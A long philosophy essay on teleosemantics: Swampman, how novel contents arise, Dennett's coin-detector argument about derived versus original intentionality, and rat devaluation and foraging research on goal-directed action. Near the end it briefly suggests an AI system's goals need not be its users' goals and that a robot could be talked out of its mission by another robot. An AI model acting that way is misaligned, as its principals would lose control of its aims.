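In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, has no ancestors, past or designer. Davidson's friends would notice nothing odd when talking to Swampman. But according to standard teleosemantics, he has no beliefs or desires because his brain has no selected functions. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to the theory.

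Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with an example about a car. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble an exact copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel in the tank. People would want to call the gauge broken, but nobody made it to measure fuel, so Dretske thinks it isn't failing to do anything. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which reports this example, notes why it may not be enough. If Swampman is conscious and has a sensation of red, it presumably *seems* to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state about something.

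Millikan and Neander reply that people's first reactions don't determine what meaning is, just as they didn't determine what water is. On their view, Swampman's states might look exactly like thoughts without being thoughts. The comparison with water is fair, but it can't support the theory by itself, because chemists had strong independent evidence that water was H₂O, while philosophers disagree about the evidence that thoughts need a history.

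Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a theory about the thoughts that actually exist, so an imaginary creature can't refute it. Others use theories of function that depend little or not at all on history, on which Swampman can think from the start.

The case is a weaker objection to claim (a) than to teleosemantics. If Swampman has thoughts, they came from a collision of particles, which had none. Selection could still be one way for meaning to arise from something meaningless, though not the only way. Even on a historical theory, Swampman may not lack thoughts for long. In Nicholas Shea's theory, a system can acquire functions through its past contributions to its own survival, among other ways. If Swampman survived his walk home by dodging cars, his inner states could begin to acquire content that day.

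### Old functions that give new meanings

People think about microwave ovens, celebrities and democracy. Nothing like these existed while natural selection was shaping the human brain, so no mechanism can have spread because it responded to them. If a state can only be about what mattered to the ancestors of the animal that has it, teleosemantics explains reasonably well what frogs' states are about but can't account for most human thoughts.

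Millikan answers that a mechanism can have a general function that gives new results in new circumstances. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff explains this with the honeybee waggle dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers.

The mechanism that produces bees' dances has what Millikan calls a relational function. Selection kept it for producing whichever dance corresponds to the location of the nectar, rather than any particular dance, and thereby sending other bees to it.

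Suppose the nectar is to the southeast today. The general function and this fact together give the mechanism a more specific function for today, which is to produce the dance for southeast and make other bees fly that way. Millikan calls this an adapted function. It can be completely new, since perhaps no bee has ever had to dance for exactly this spot, but it is still the old function with today's facts filled in, just as "match the background" becomes "turn green" for a chameleon on a leaf.

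The dance itself is new, so it has no history of selection. It gets a derived function from the mechanism that made it. The mechanism makes the dance to send bees southeast and bring in nectar, so these also become functions of the dance. The dance inherits only the functions that the mechanism performs through it.

The result is a new signal about a place that may never have mattered to any bee before, and it can be false if the nectar is somewhere else. Roloff thinks human concepts work in a similar way. Suppose people have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across and then collect information about it. When someone first hears about democracy, the mechanism acquires the function of forming a concept of democracy, and the new concept gets the function of collecting information about democracies.

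Garson doubts that this can explain many new meanings. Bees can represent new places because parts of their dance vary, such as its angle, but varying these parts can never produce a dance about communism. Roloff replies that this limit comes from the bees' mechanism, which has a narrow relational function, and that a mechanism that forms concepts could have a much wider function.

That is a fair answer to Garson, but it depends heavily on the mechanism, and Roloff argues only that such a mechanism is plausible, without identifying one. "Whatever they have just come across" is also vague. A child who first hears about democracy in a lesson on Athens comes across democracy, voting, Athens and a teacher at the same time. Something has to make the new concept about democracy rather than the others, so the frog's problem recurs at a higher level.

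Derived functions, and the new meanings they provide, also depend on an older mechanism that selection has already shaped. A brand-new mechanism, like the mutant bacterium's way of digesting sugar, has no selected function to pass on to its products.

### Selection within a lifetime

In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau look for a source of new functions in learning itself. They imagine a rat in an unfamiliar place with edible red things and inedible blue things. Red things activate one neuron and blue things another. Both neurons connect to a third, which makes the rat feed. The rat gets a reward when it eats the red things and nothing when it eats the blue ones, so its brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the other.

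According to Garson's generalised theory of function, the surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding when red things are present, because that is why it outlasted its rival. When active, it represents something edible according to Millikan's approach, or something red according to Neander's. Either way, the rat has a representation that evolution did not supply.

Real learning is more complicated, but Garson and Papineau cite evidence that it works in roughly this way. Unexpected rewards make certain neurons release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. Dopamine then plausibly strengthens the connections that were active when the reward came, though Garson and Papineau acknowledge that scientists understand this step less clearly.

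Not all learning involves this kind of competition. A dog that often hears a bell before it gets food learns to expect food when the bell rings, because neurons that are active together become connected, whether or not the connection is useful. Garson and Papineau accept that Millikan's derived functions are the right explanation of this case. They also accept that evolution shaped all the familiar kinds of learning by reward to produce useful new traits, so her theory would usually assign the same functions as theirs.

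The two theories differ over addictive drugs. Cocaine and alcohol make the brain release dopamine, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking them, even though there is no biological benefit. Garson and Papineau think the strengthened connections have the function of getting the person more of the drug. They think this can't be a derived function, because evolution shaped learning by reward to reinforce behaviour that had brought real benefits.

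Roloff disagrees, arguing that Millikan never required a mechanism to work under fully normal conditions for its products to have derived functions. If she had, her theory would rule out false beliefs, which also come from mechanisms that have not worked quite as selection favoured. The product only has to come about in a way that is close enough to normal, and drugs meet this condition because they strengthen connections by the usual chemical process.

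Roloff may well be right that the connections have *some* derived function, but it is less clear that the function is to get the drug. A function inherited from learning by reward would seem to involve real benefits, which the addict isn't seeking. Garson and Papineau's theory gives the simpler result that the behaviour is for getting cocaine, which is also what the addict wants. That makes addiction a good example of an aim that works through a mechanism that evolved for other ends. This result still depends on Garson's claim that competing connections form a population on which selection can act, and Roloff doubts that anyone has shown this.

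Trial and error could shape concepts too. Garson and Papineau borrow an idea from Millikan's later work and imagine someone who has one concept for both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation because he can't tell them apart. He eats some and concludes that it is sweet, then eats some more and concludes that it isn't. The contradiction makes him give up the concept or split it in two. Concepts that keep producing contradictions would disappear, leaving those that track a single thing.

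### New cases of an old ability

Some new contents may need neither a derived function nor a new round of selection. Neander's theory has trouble with a colour or shape that no perceptual system has ever encountered, because selection can't have favoured a response that never happened. But a trait's functions can also be described as the dispositions that selection kept it for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Fabian Hundertmark among others.

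Hundertmark uses the idea to explain how animals perceive new things. A kitchen scale can weigh 312 grams of flour even if nobody has ever put exactly that much on it, because the weight is within its range. Similarly, if a disposition to respond differently to different shades helped an animal's ancestors, the animal exercises that same disposition when it responds to a new shade. The response therefore has a function, and the state it produces can be about the new shade.

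This works well for shades and shapes but probably not for microwave ovens, because no one has a general ability to see objects as microwave ovens until they have learned what microwave ovens are. It also depends on how broadly the helpful disposition is described. A frog that snaps at a pellet is exercising a disposition that helped its ancestors, which leaves the old question of whether the frog is making a mistake.

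New desires raise the same difficulty as new beliefs. Papineau held that a desire is about the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. His critics give the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Nobody has wanted that before, so no process can have favoured the desire for its effects. Papineau could reply that John already has concepts of phones, burying and trees from other beliefs and desires, and has only combined them in a new way. This reply still needs to be worked out in detail, but it seems to be the right kind for most human intentions. The woman with the dentist's appointment doesn't need a new function for "Thursday at ten" if she can already think about days and hours.

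### Whether reuse creates content or only exploits it

The mechanisms described so far produce new content by making something new, such as a dance or a connection, but a reused structure may have carried the relevant information all along. In 2006, Robert Cummins and colleagues used the term "unexploited content" for information that is in a structure before the system containing it can use it. For example, someone might buy a map to drive between two towns and years later use it to find out which of two lakes is larger, which is information the map contained from the beginning. Cummins and colleagues argued that a system can learn to use content only if the content is already there. If content depends on use, as teleosemantics seems to imply, it would not exist until the system had learned to use it.

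A map has a maker who meant it to be accurate, so an animal is a better test. Suppose a rat has learned its way around a maze and has something like a map of it in its brain. The rat has only used the map to follow one route to food, but the map also specifies the direction of a shortcut the rat has never taken. One day the usual route is blocked and the rat takes the shortcut.

The map plausibly represented the shortcut before that day, since a map that put the shortcut on the wrong side of the maze would have been wrong even before the rat tried to use the shortcut. This is compatible with teleosemantics if the mechanism that builds such maps has the relational function of making them match the layout of a place. Each part of a map then has the derived function of matching its own part of that place, including parts that the rat has never used. In this case, reuse draws on content that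 the map already had.

Other information is there only by accident. A large monkey's alarm call is probably deeper than a small one's, so its pitch carries some information about the caller's size. If no vervet pays attention to pitch, a squeaky call from a large monkey with a sore throat doesn't misrepresent her size. Now suppose that vervets learn to ignore squeaky calls because young monkeys often give false alarms, and that this habit lasts because it saves them trouble. The large monkey's squeaky call would then mislead them, and on Millikan's theory it could misrepresent her as young.

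The correlation between pitch and size was the same before and after the new use began. But the new use made it possible for the call to be wrong, and if content requires the possibility of error, the new use created content. Cummins and colleagues are therefore right about structures that already represent something as a whole, like the rat's map. Their argument is weaker where a structure only happens to correlate with something, because the structure then carries information that can be used but nothing yet that could be false.

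Reuse creates fewer new meanings on Neander's theory than on Millikan's. If the frog's descendants came to use the same signal for dodging wasps as well as for catching food, Millikan's approach would give the signal a second content once that use had a function, but on Neander's theory it would still represent only something small, dark and moving. Neander's theory may describe much reuse in perception better, because a signal about how things look can serve many purposes without needing a new meaning for each one.

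Goals can't exist unused, as information can. The rat's map may show the way out of the maze long before the rat wants to leave, but the map doesn't make it want to. Similarly, a monkey that tracks which fruit a rival is after has a state about the rival's aim, but it might use this only to keep out of the way. For the fruit to become the monkey's own goal, a state representing getting the fruit would have to start steering what the monkey does.

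## Whether meaning that comes from a designer or from evolution is borrowed

A map gets its meaning from the people who make and use it. If natural selection gave human thoughts their meaning, that meaning might be borrowed from evolution in the same way. Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that it is borrowed, just as the meaning of maps and machines is, and that nobody has any other kind.

### Original and derived intentionality

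The written word "Napoleon" has derived intentionality, as Dennett and Haugeland explain, because people who have beliefs about Napoleon use it to communicate. By John Haugeland's own, more exact definition, intentionality is derived if it comes from the intentionality of something else *with the same content*, and original if it doesn't. A reader quotes this definition in a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether minds can extend into notebooks and other tools.

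Haugeland also argued that some intentionality must be original. The image on a photocopy comes from another image, which may itself be a photocopy, but there has to be a first page that isn't a photocopy.

The philosopher John Searle thought human minds are the original source of the meaning that other things borrow. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a room and following a rule book for rearranging Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside take the sheets he passes out for sensible answers, though the characters mean nothing to him. Searle concluded that running a program doesn't give a computer any understanding, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who use it. Human mental states, in his view, have intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on any observer.

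Many people share the intuition that any meaning in a machine is borrowed from people. Dennett and Haugeland describe a computer that answers questions from an encyclopedia someone has loaded into it. Naive users might think they were talking to somebody, but the computer is still a tool. A chess program seems more independent because it has a goal, but that goal also came from people. Dennett and Haugeland say this intuition has convinced many thinkers that no artefact could have the kind of intentionality people have, even though it is not really an argument.

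### The coin detector that moved to Panama

Dennett's example is a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters, the US 25-cent coins, and rejects other objects. He calls the device a "two-bitser", after an old name for a quarter. A quarter puts it into a physical state, Q, and it is natural to say that Q means "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a slug, a worthless metal disc, also puts the device into Q, and people say that the machine has made a mistake.

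The laws of physics explain equally well why the slug works and why the quarter works. A complete physical description of the device would let someone list everything that triggers Q, but not determine which of those triggers are right and which are wrong. Q is about quarters, rather than quarters or slugs, only because the machine's designers and owners want quarters.

Now someone ships the machine to Panama, where people use the quarter-balboa. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters between 1966 and 1984, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. The machine works exactly as before, but its new owner wants it to accept quarter-balboas.

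| What triggers state Q | In the United States | In Panama, once the owner uses the machine for quarter-balboas |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| Metal slug | Error | Error |

Nothing inside the machine determines when the meaning changed. Dennett imagines adding a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service and isn't reset for the journey. The counter would record part of the machine's past, but it is hard to see why that should make the first Panamanian coin an error. If the government of Panama had ordered a device built to the same plan, its state would have meant "quarter-balboa" from the start.

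Dennett, following Millikan, answers that the change in meaning depends on selection. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picked the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, Q means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin. If the machine arrived by mistake, Q means nothing at first and comes to mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

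### From machines to people

Dennett then imagines someone who wants to be alive in the year 2401 and has to spend the centuries until then asleep in a capsule. The sleeper can't count on his descendants to look after the capsule, so he builds a giant robot around it. The robot has to find energy, recognise dangers and make its own plans, because he won't be awake to guide it. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot never really sees or plans anything, however well it copes.

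The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that whatever people say about the robot, they must also say about themselves. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. What the coin detector's state means depends on the use for which people selected the device.
2. Natural selection selected human organs and brains for certain uses.
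3. What human thoughts mean depends on those uses in the same way.
4. Meaning that depends on such a use is derived from whatever did the selecting.
5. So the meaning of human thoughts is as derived as the meaning of the coin detector's state.

A shopping list in someone's head would then be no more intrinsically about groceries than a list on paper.

Most of Dennett's opponents accept step 1, but Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely agrees with him, argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) that the drinks machine is a bad example because it has no goal. A thermostat does things that bring a room to a certain temperature, but a drinks machine does nothing to get coins into itself. Its behaviour is also so simple that people could stop calling any of its states errors and lose very little, but it wouldn't follow that animals never make errors.

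Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that he chose such a simple device so that nobody would think there was a deep fact about what its state means. He challenges anyone who believes there are deeper facts about people to say which feature of a more complicated system creates those facts.

### Whether natural selection gives brains a use

Searle rejects step 2, the claim that natural selection selected brains *for* something. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* quotes his view that functions "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative". A piece of metal is a screwdriver because people treat it as one, and Searle thinks a heart has the function of pumping only because people value survival. He thinks Darwin's achievement was to remove purpose from nature, so philosophers can't use Darwin's theory to show that nature has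 purposes.

This position is consistent but not very convincing. *Naturalizing intentionality* gives the example of the blink reflex, whose purpose is to keep sand out of the eye. That purpose isn't mental and doesn't come from anything mental. Searle could reply that it is a purpose only by analogy with what people design. But the reflex has a selected function simply because selection kept it for protecting eyes, which would have happened even if nobody had ever valued eyes.

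*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) raises two other doubts about step 2. The first comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that selection doesn't explain why an individual has its traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper teeth, and her daughter inherits them. The mutation and inheritance explain the daughter's teeth. The daughter would have had the same teeth even if her blunt-toothed uncle had lived instead of starving.

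Nanay doesn't rely on the point about individuals, because Dennett could settle for explaining why a trait is common in a population. Nanay is more concerned about Sober's further claim that selection only removes variants and never creates them. Neander replies that selection helps create traits when its effects build up over generations. An eye, for example, takes many mutations. Once selection has spread an early mutation through a population, many more animals carry it, so the next useful mutation is more likely to arise in an animal where it can build on the first.

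Nanay leaves that dispute open and objects only that Dennett's argument depends on its outcome. The argument probably doesn't depend on it, because a heart's selected function depends on why selection kept earlier hearts, whatever first produced them. A process that only removes variants can therefore still give hearts a function.

Nanay's second doubt is about what makes two organs the same type of thing. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or others of its type, to do that. But selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, not on the heart in that person's chest. Dennett therefore needs a reason to count them as the same type, and Nanay argues that every available reason fails:

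- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping, the explanation is circular, because function is what it was supposed to explain.
- If hearts are whatever has a certain shape, malformed hearts don't count, and neither do the hearts of many other species.
- If hearts are whatever descends from earlier hearts by copying, then an eagle's wing is the same type of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, because one descends from the other.

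Counting only recent ancestors doesn't seem to answer the last point, because eagles' eyes and amphibians' eyes seem to be the same type although their common ancestors lived just as long ago. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection has favoured eyes for the same thing throughout and forelimbs for different things. What counts as recent would then depend on function, and the explanation would be circular again.

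The circle can be avoided, though. A biologist can trace the eagle's forelimb back through its ancestors without first deciding whether to call it a wing or a leg, and then find that selection in the later part of that history has favoured it for flying. The limb gets its function from this history, and the biologist can decide what to call it afterwards. So step 2 seems safe, at least for organs with a long history of selection.

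### Whether thoughts get their meaning from those uses

When Dennett first brought up the vending machine in a discussion with Jerry Fodor, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts. Fodor accepted that the machine's meaning is derived but denied step 3, that human thoughts get their meaning in the same way.

Dennett illustrates the disagreement with a man called Jones, who sees a horse through his window and thinks "horse". Another planet has animals called schmorses, which only trained biologists with special equipment can tell from horses. If someone secretly moves Jones there and he sees a schmorse, he could be wrongly thinking "horse" or rightly thinking "schmorse". Fodor and Searle believe there is a fact about which he is thinking, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, as with the first coin in Panama.

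Fodor tried to explain how thoughts could have a definite meaning without help from a designer or from evolution. A cow in bad light can make someone think "horse", but only because horses cause that thought. Horses would still cause it even if cows never did. On Fodor's theory, this asymmetry is why the thought is about horses and the cow is a mistake. Dennett objects that the asymmetry doesn't settle whether the thought is about horses or about anything that looks just like a horse, since a lookalike (a "schmorse") would trigger the thought in exactly the way that horses do.

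Bennett suggests a way to identify an animal's errors without looking at its evolution. Suppose an animal catches flies but sometimes swallows a bit of windblown bark. This raises the same question as the frog and the pellet. If the animal also catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably wanted a fly and mistook the bark for one. People judged each other's beliefs and wants from behaviour long before anyone had heard of natural selection. So evolution can't be the only basis for saying what an animal thinks, contrary to Dennett's claim.

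Dennett replies that when one theorist attributes a goal to an animal, another can treat that goal as shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. This warning is fair for frogs, but less convincing for an animal that gets its food by running, swimming and climbing, and that starts to dig when it can only reach food that way.

Bennett does think evolution can help justify expecting such an animal to dig. The expectation is reasonable if selection kept the animal's various abilities because they brought food, or if the animal can learn from experience. Millikan makes a similar point in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* about a corner of a page where the ink marks happen to match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. Nobody could infer that the rest of the page matches the rest of Stockholm unless the marks came from a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are a reason to expect more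 only if something has shaped the animal to act sensibly.

Dennett thinks step 3 has two uncomfortable consequences. People have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, and when two accounts of a mechanism's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about what its states mean. Millikan agrees that functions fix the meaning of thoughts but rejects the second consequence, because poor evidence about history doesn't make the history indefinite. There would still be a fact about why the franchise holder chose the machine even if his papers were lost in a fire.

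She accepts that some meanings are vague, as with the frog's signal, but thinks this vagueness doesn't spread to everything else an animal represents. She is also unconcerned about traits that change their use, because any uncertainty about their function is temporary, and selection will usually favour them for both the old use and the new one for a while.

### Whether evolution has any meaning to lend

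According to step 4, meaning that depends on a selected use is derived from whatever did the selecting. This makes sense for the coin detector, because the franchise holder has thoughts about quarter-balboas, but natural selection has no thoughts. Dennett saw that it was embarrassing for real meaning to depend on something that means things only metaphorically. He used the term "Unmeant Meaner" for a source of meaning that doesn't get its own meaning from anything else, and applied it to genes rather than people. Foss (1994), in *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance*, argues that people are Unmeant Meaners. An obvious reason to agree is that evolution doesn't mean anything, so people can't get their meaning from it.

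Dennett's defence is that selection can respond to a reason without representing it. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm, although nothing in the process represented either fact. This is true, and selected functions depend on it, but it doesn't show that our meaning is borrowed. By Haugeland's definition, a person's thought that Saturn has moons is derived only if it comes from something else with that content. There was a reason why selection favoured brains that can learn, but it had nothing to do with Saturn.

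In a comment on the blog post that discusses Haugeland, Fred Adams distinguishes two ways a thought can be derived. A thought is *causally* derived if some process produced the mind that has it, and *semantically* derived if another mind gave it its meaning. Every thought is causally derived, but the first thoughts on earth can't have been semantically derived, because there were no earlier minds to give them meaning.

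In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Adams and Aizawa (2006) find four conclusions in Dennett's work: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The second and third are hard to combine, because saying that human intentionality is *only* derived relies on the distinction. Adams and Aizawa add that even if people are born with some knowledge, their genes don't use it to represent anything.

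Their criticism of step 4 seems right. Dennett traces borrowed meaning back to a process that represents nothing, and he sees this as an advantage because it stops the regress that Haugeland described. But if nothing before the first thoughts had meaning, the meaning of those thoughts was original in Haugeland's sense. Dennett's history of meaning is then a version of claim (a), that states with meaning can come from processes without any, and calling it borrowing is misleading.

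Under Haugeland's definition, a girl's concept of democracy may be derived if she learned it from her teacher, because the teacher's concept has the same content. This is awkward, because she can think about democracy for the rest of her life without her teacher's help.

### Where meaning came from and what it depends on now

The girl's case shows that the debate has confused the question of where a state's meaning came from with the question of whether the state would still have that meaning if nobody else interpreted it. In a related complaint about the dispute between Dennett and Searle, Van Moer says that philosophers confuse "original" with "intrinsic" intentionality. The philosopher Richard Menary, quoted in the blog post *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011), asks why the way a representation got its content should matter to whether it is part of someone's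 thinking.

The coin detector's first meaning came from its designers, and its present meaning depends on its owner. If everyone in Panama starts to treat it as a detector of quarter-balboas, they can't all be wrong about what its state means, because it has no meaning apart from their use. If people disappeared, it would go on accepting and rejecting coins, but none of its states would count as an error for it or anyone else.

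A map gets its meaning from a mapmaker, and that meaning may survive a long period in which nobody reads the map. Clay tablets in a script that nobody can now read presumably still record whatever their writers recorded. But the map's meaning depends on conventions that people once had, and the map does nothing with its contents. The maplike state in a rat's brain is about a maze without depending on any conventions, and the rat uses it to find food.

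Natural selection shaped the brain of the woman with the dentist's appointment, other people taught her the word "dentist", and the receptionist chose the time. But her intention guides what she does, whatever anyone else believes about it. If all her friends read her diary and decided that she meant to get a haircut, they would be wrong, and she would still go to the dentist.

Other people may affect the exact content of some of a person's thoughts. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because doctors use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints, and he means by the word what they mean. Van Moer argues that a single thing's intentionality can be partly intrinsic and partly relative to observers. In Burge's example, the patient's thought depends on other people's usage but is still his own. He worries about his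 thigh and goes to see a doctor, even though he needs the doctor to tell him what arthritis is.

The sleeper's robot is the most useful test because the two answers conflict completely in its case. Everything in it came from a designer, yet for centuries its states guide it to energy and away from danger while the designer is unconscious and nobody else interprets them. Suppose it mistakes a painted wall for an open road, hits the wall, backs away and finds another route. The robot corrects the error by its own standards, much as Bennett's animal shows by its other behaviour that it wanted flies. Dretske thought that such a robot could acquire original intentionality by learning, but couldn't have it when it was first built. Dennett answered that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection should be able to do the same for states animals are born with.

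A designer therefore doesn't automatically own the meaning of what he builds, which weakens the quick argument that an AI system's goals are only its users' goals. A system may also stop serving its maker's purposes. Dennett notes that another robot might persuade the sleeper's robot to give up its mission and even destroy itself. The sleeper would have good reason to complain, but he could hardly explain the robot's behavior by citing the purpose he built it for.

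## How intentional action in animals was built from older mechanisms

A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food, or it may press out of habit when it sees the lever. The two look the same as long as the rat wants the food. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them by making the food unappealing. Their test identifies actions that depend on a goal, which are the actions an evolutionary account has to explain.

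### Spoiling the reward

The test, called outcome devaluation, has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the same pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. It learns to refuse the pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything.

Pressing produces no pellets in the last stage. If it did, the rat could learn to stop because pressing now led to something unpleasant, even if it had never had the pellets in mind. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

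In their 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson also checked that illness alone didn't explain why the rats pressed the lever less. Each rat received two kinds of pellet, one that it earned by pressing and one that it got regardless of what it did. Rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free ones.

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluation depended on practice. Devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it falls when the food loses its value, and a habit if it doesn't. This definition of "goal-directed" is stricter than Nagel's, which is based on plasticity and persistence, because it requires the animal to represent the outcome.

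A milder way to lower a food's value is to let the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice were given either the flavour of drink they had been working for or a different flavour for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training then pressed less after the flavour they had worked for than after the other one, so they weren't simply less hungry.

Animals that keep pressing a lever for food may still know that the food is bad. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that pressed as much as ever after lithium chloride had put them off the food. Their dislike did affect how often they went to the food tray, which they visited less than rats that had not been put off the food.

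In 1985, Dickinson suggested an explanation for why practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. A rat that is still learning presses a lever at varying rates, and it gets more food when it presses more. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences this connection, but seeing the lever still makes it press. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* proposes instead that habits take over because working out the results of an action takes time. Once an animal has enough experience to know which action is best, looking ahead is no longer worth the delay, so it relies on a stored value that changes only when it acts and gets a different result.

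Factors other than practice also affect whether devaluation reduces pressing. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation reduced pressing after 16 training sessions but not after 31, much as Adams would have expected. But it also had no effect after two or eight sessions, when the rats did not yet distinguish the lever they had trained with from an unfamiliar one. An animal early in training can therefore fail the devaluation test without having a habit. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* found that pressing became insensitive to devaluation within a few sessions when the appearance of the lever marked the start of each trial. In contrast, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats with at least 100 sessions of working for alcohol still pressed less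 after drinking some.

A rat that passes the test has the kind of goal-representing inner state that Okasha was looking for. It is less clear whether the rat has an intention. The test shows only that the food's value affects the rat's pressing at the time, not that the rat is committed to anything in advance, as the woman with the dentist's appointment is. We can reasonably credit the rat with a simple intention to get the food, but not with a plan.

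The test doesn't show how the ability evolved. Within one rat's life, the change runs in the opposite direction to claim (a), because an action that began with a goal can continue, and still look purposeful, after the goal has stopped guiding it.

### From finding food to searching memory

The ability to act for the sake of an outcome presumably evolved from something simpler. In *Animal Foraging and the Evolution of Goal-Directed Cognition*, Hills (2006) argues that this ability came from a way of looking for food, which animals later used to control their attention and search their memories.

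A housefly that finds a drop of sugar starts to turn often, which keeps it close to where there may be more. If it finds no more, it turns less and less and moves away in a straighter line. Biologists call this area-restricted search. Worms, leeches, ladybirds, rodents and people all do it, probably because food tends to come in patches.

Hills tested how easily area-restricted search could evolve by simulating a population of foragers. Each forager inherited three numbers that set how sharply it turned while on food, how sharply it turned while off food, and how long it took to change from the first to the second after leaving food. The numbers were random at first, and better foragers had more offspring. Area-restricted search evolved whenever the food was in patches. When finding one piece of food gave no information about where the next was, the population did not settle on a strategy.

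A forager like this doesn't need to represent food that isn't there. A chemical that builds up during feeding and then decays could control its turning. The resulting behaviour fits the definition of goal-directed fairly well, but it wouldn't pass a devaluation test.

Hills thinks that dopamine, the chemical involved in learning from rewards, does much of this work in animals. His evidence comes from very different species:

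- The nematode worm *C. elegans* turns often when someone takes it off its food, then less often over the next 30 minutes. Extra dopamine makes it turn more, and drugs that block dopamine abolish the search. Disabling certain receptors for glutamate, another signalling chemical, removes dopamine's effect.
- Fruit flies given a little cocaine walk in circles for up to five minutes. Flies with about a tenth of the normal dopamine don't start circling, but a drug that restores their dopamine also restores the effect.
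- Mice that can't make dopamine fail to eat or look for food normally, and recover when researchers supply it.
- In frogs and toads, dopamine helps to control how they keep their attention on prey.
- In mammals, dopamine adjusts the effect of glutamate in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select movements. The connections resemble those in the worm, but far more signals arrive from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cells that release dopamine can also come to respond to a cue that predicts a reward.
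- People who had taken L-dopa, which raises dopamine, were slower to recognise a word after seeing one that was only indirectly related to it, such as "snow" after "summer". In Hills's interpretation, their thoughts stayed closer to where they had started.

Most of these results come from experiments, but each experiment tests what dopamine does in one species. The claim that all these animals inherited a single mechanism, which vertebrates later used for thinking, is inferred from comparing species. The inference is reasonable because the same two chemicals interact similarly in worms, flies and mice, which have been evolving separately for over half a billion years. But dopamine might have had a very general function in their common ancestor, such as changing how readily other cells respond, which different lineages then used independently for food search and for thought.

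Hills thought this alternative unlikely, because in vertebrates the striatum controls both movement and goal-directed thought. But he admitted that nobody had identified where the striatum came from. In *Deep Homology of Arthropod Central Complex and Vertebrate Basal Ganglia* (2013), Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth partly filled this gap by arguing that the striatum and its neighbours share an origin with a structure in the middle of the insect brain that helps to control movement. Their evidence was that similar genes build both and both use dopamine. If they are right, the mechanism for selecting actions is very old, though this wouldn't establish that its original function was finding food.

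Later behavioural evidence gives the hypothesis some support. In *Search in External and Internal Spaces*, Thomas Hills, Peter Todd and Robert Goldstone (2008) asked people to look for hidden resources on a screen and then to make words from sets of letters. Those who had searched a screen with clumped resources stayed longer with each set of letters. Searching in space can therefore affect how someone searches memory a few minutes later. The hypothesis predicts this effect, but it would also occur if people carried over a strategy that had just worked.

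The evidence from disorders is weaker. Hills arranges human conditions on a scale from too much persistence, as in obsessive-compulsive disorder, to too little, as in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and links the two ends to high and low dopamine. Drugs that act on dopamine help some patients with several of these conditions, but a drug can relieve a symptom without acting on its cause. Hills also accepts that other mechanisms are involved, particularly in schizophrenia.

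The devaluation experiments also challenge the idea that more dopamine means more focus on a goal. Amphetamine causes the release of dopamine, but rats exposed to it form habits faster, so they persist in the action while caring less about its result. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats given a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor kept pressing even when pressing delivered the food that had made them ill. The type of receptor, which Hills had named as an open question, clearly matters.

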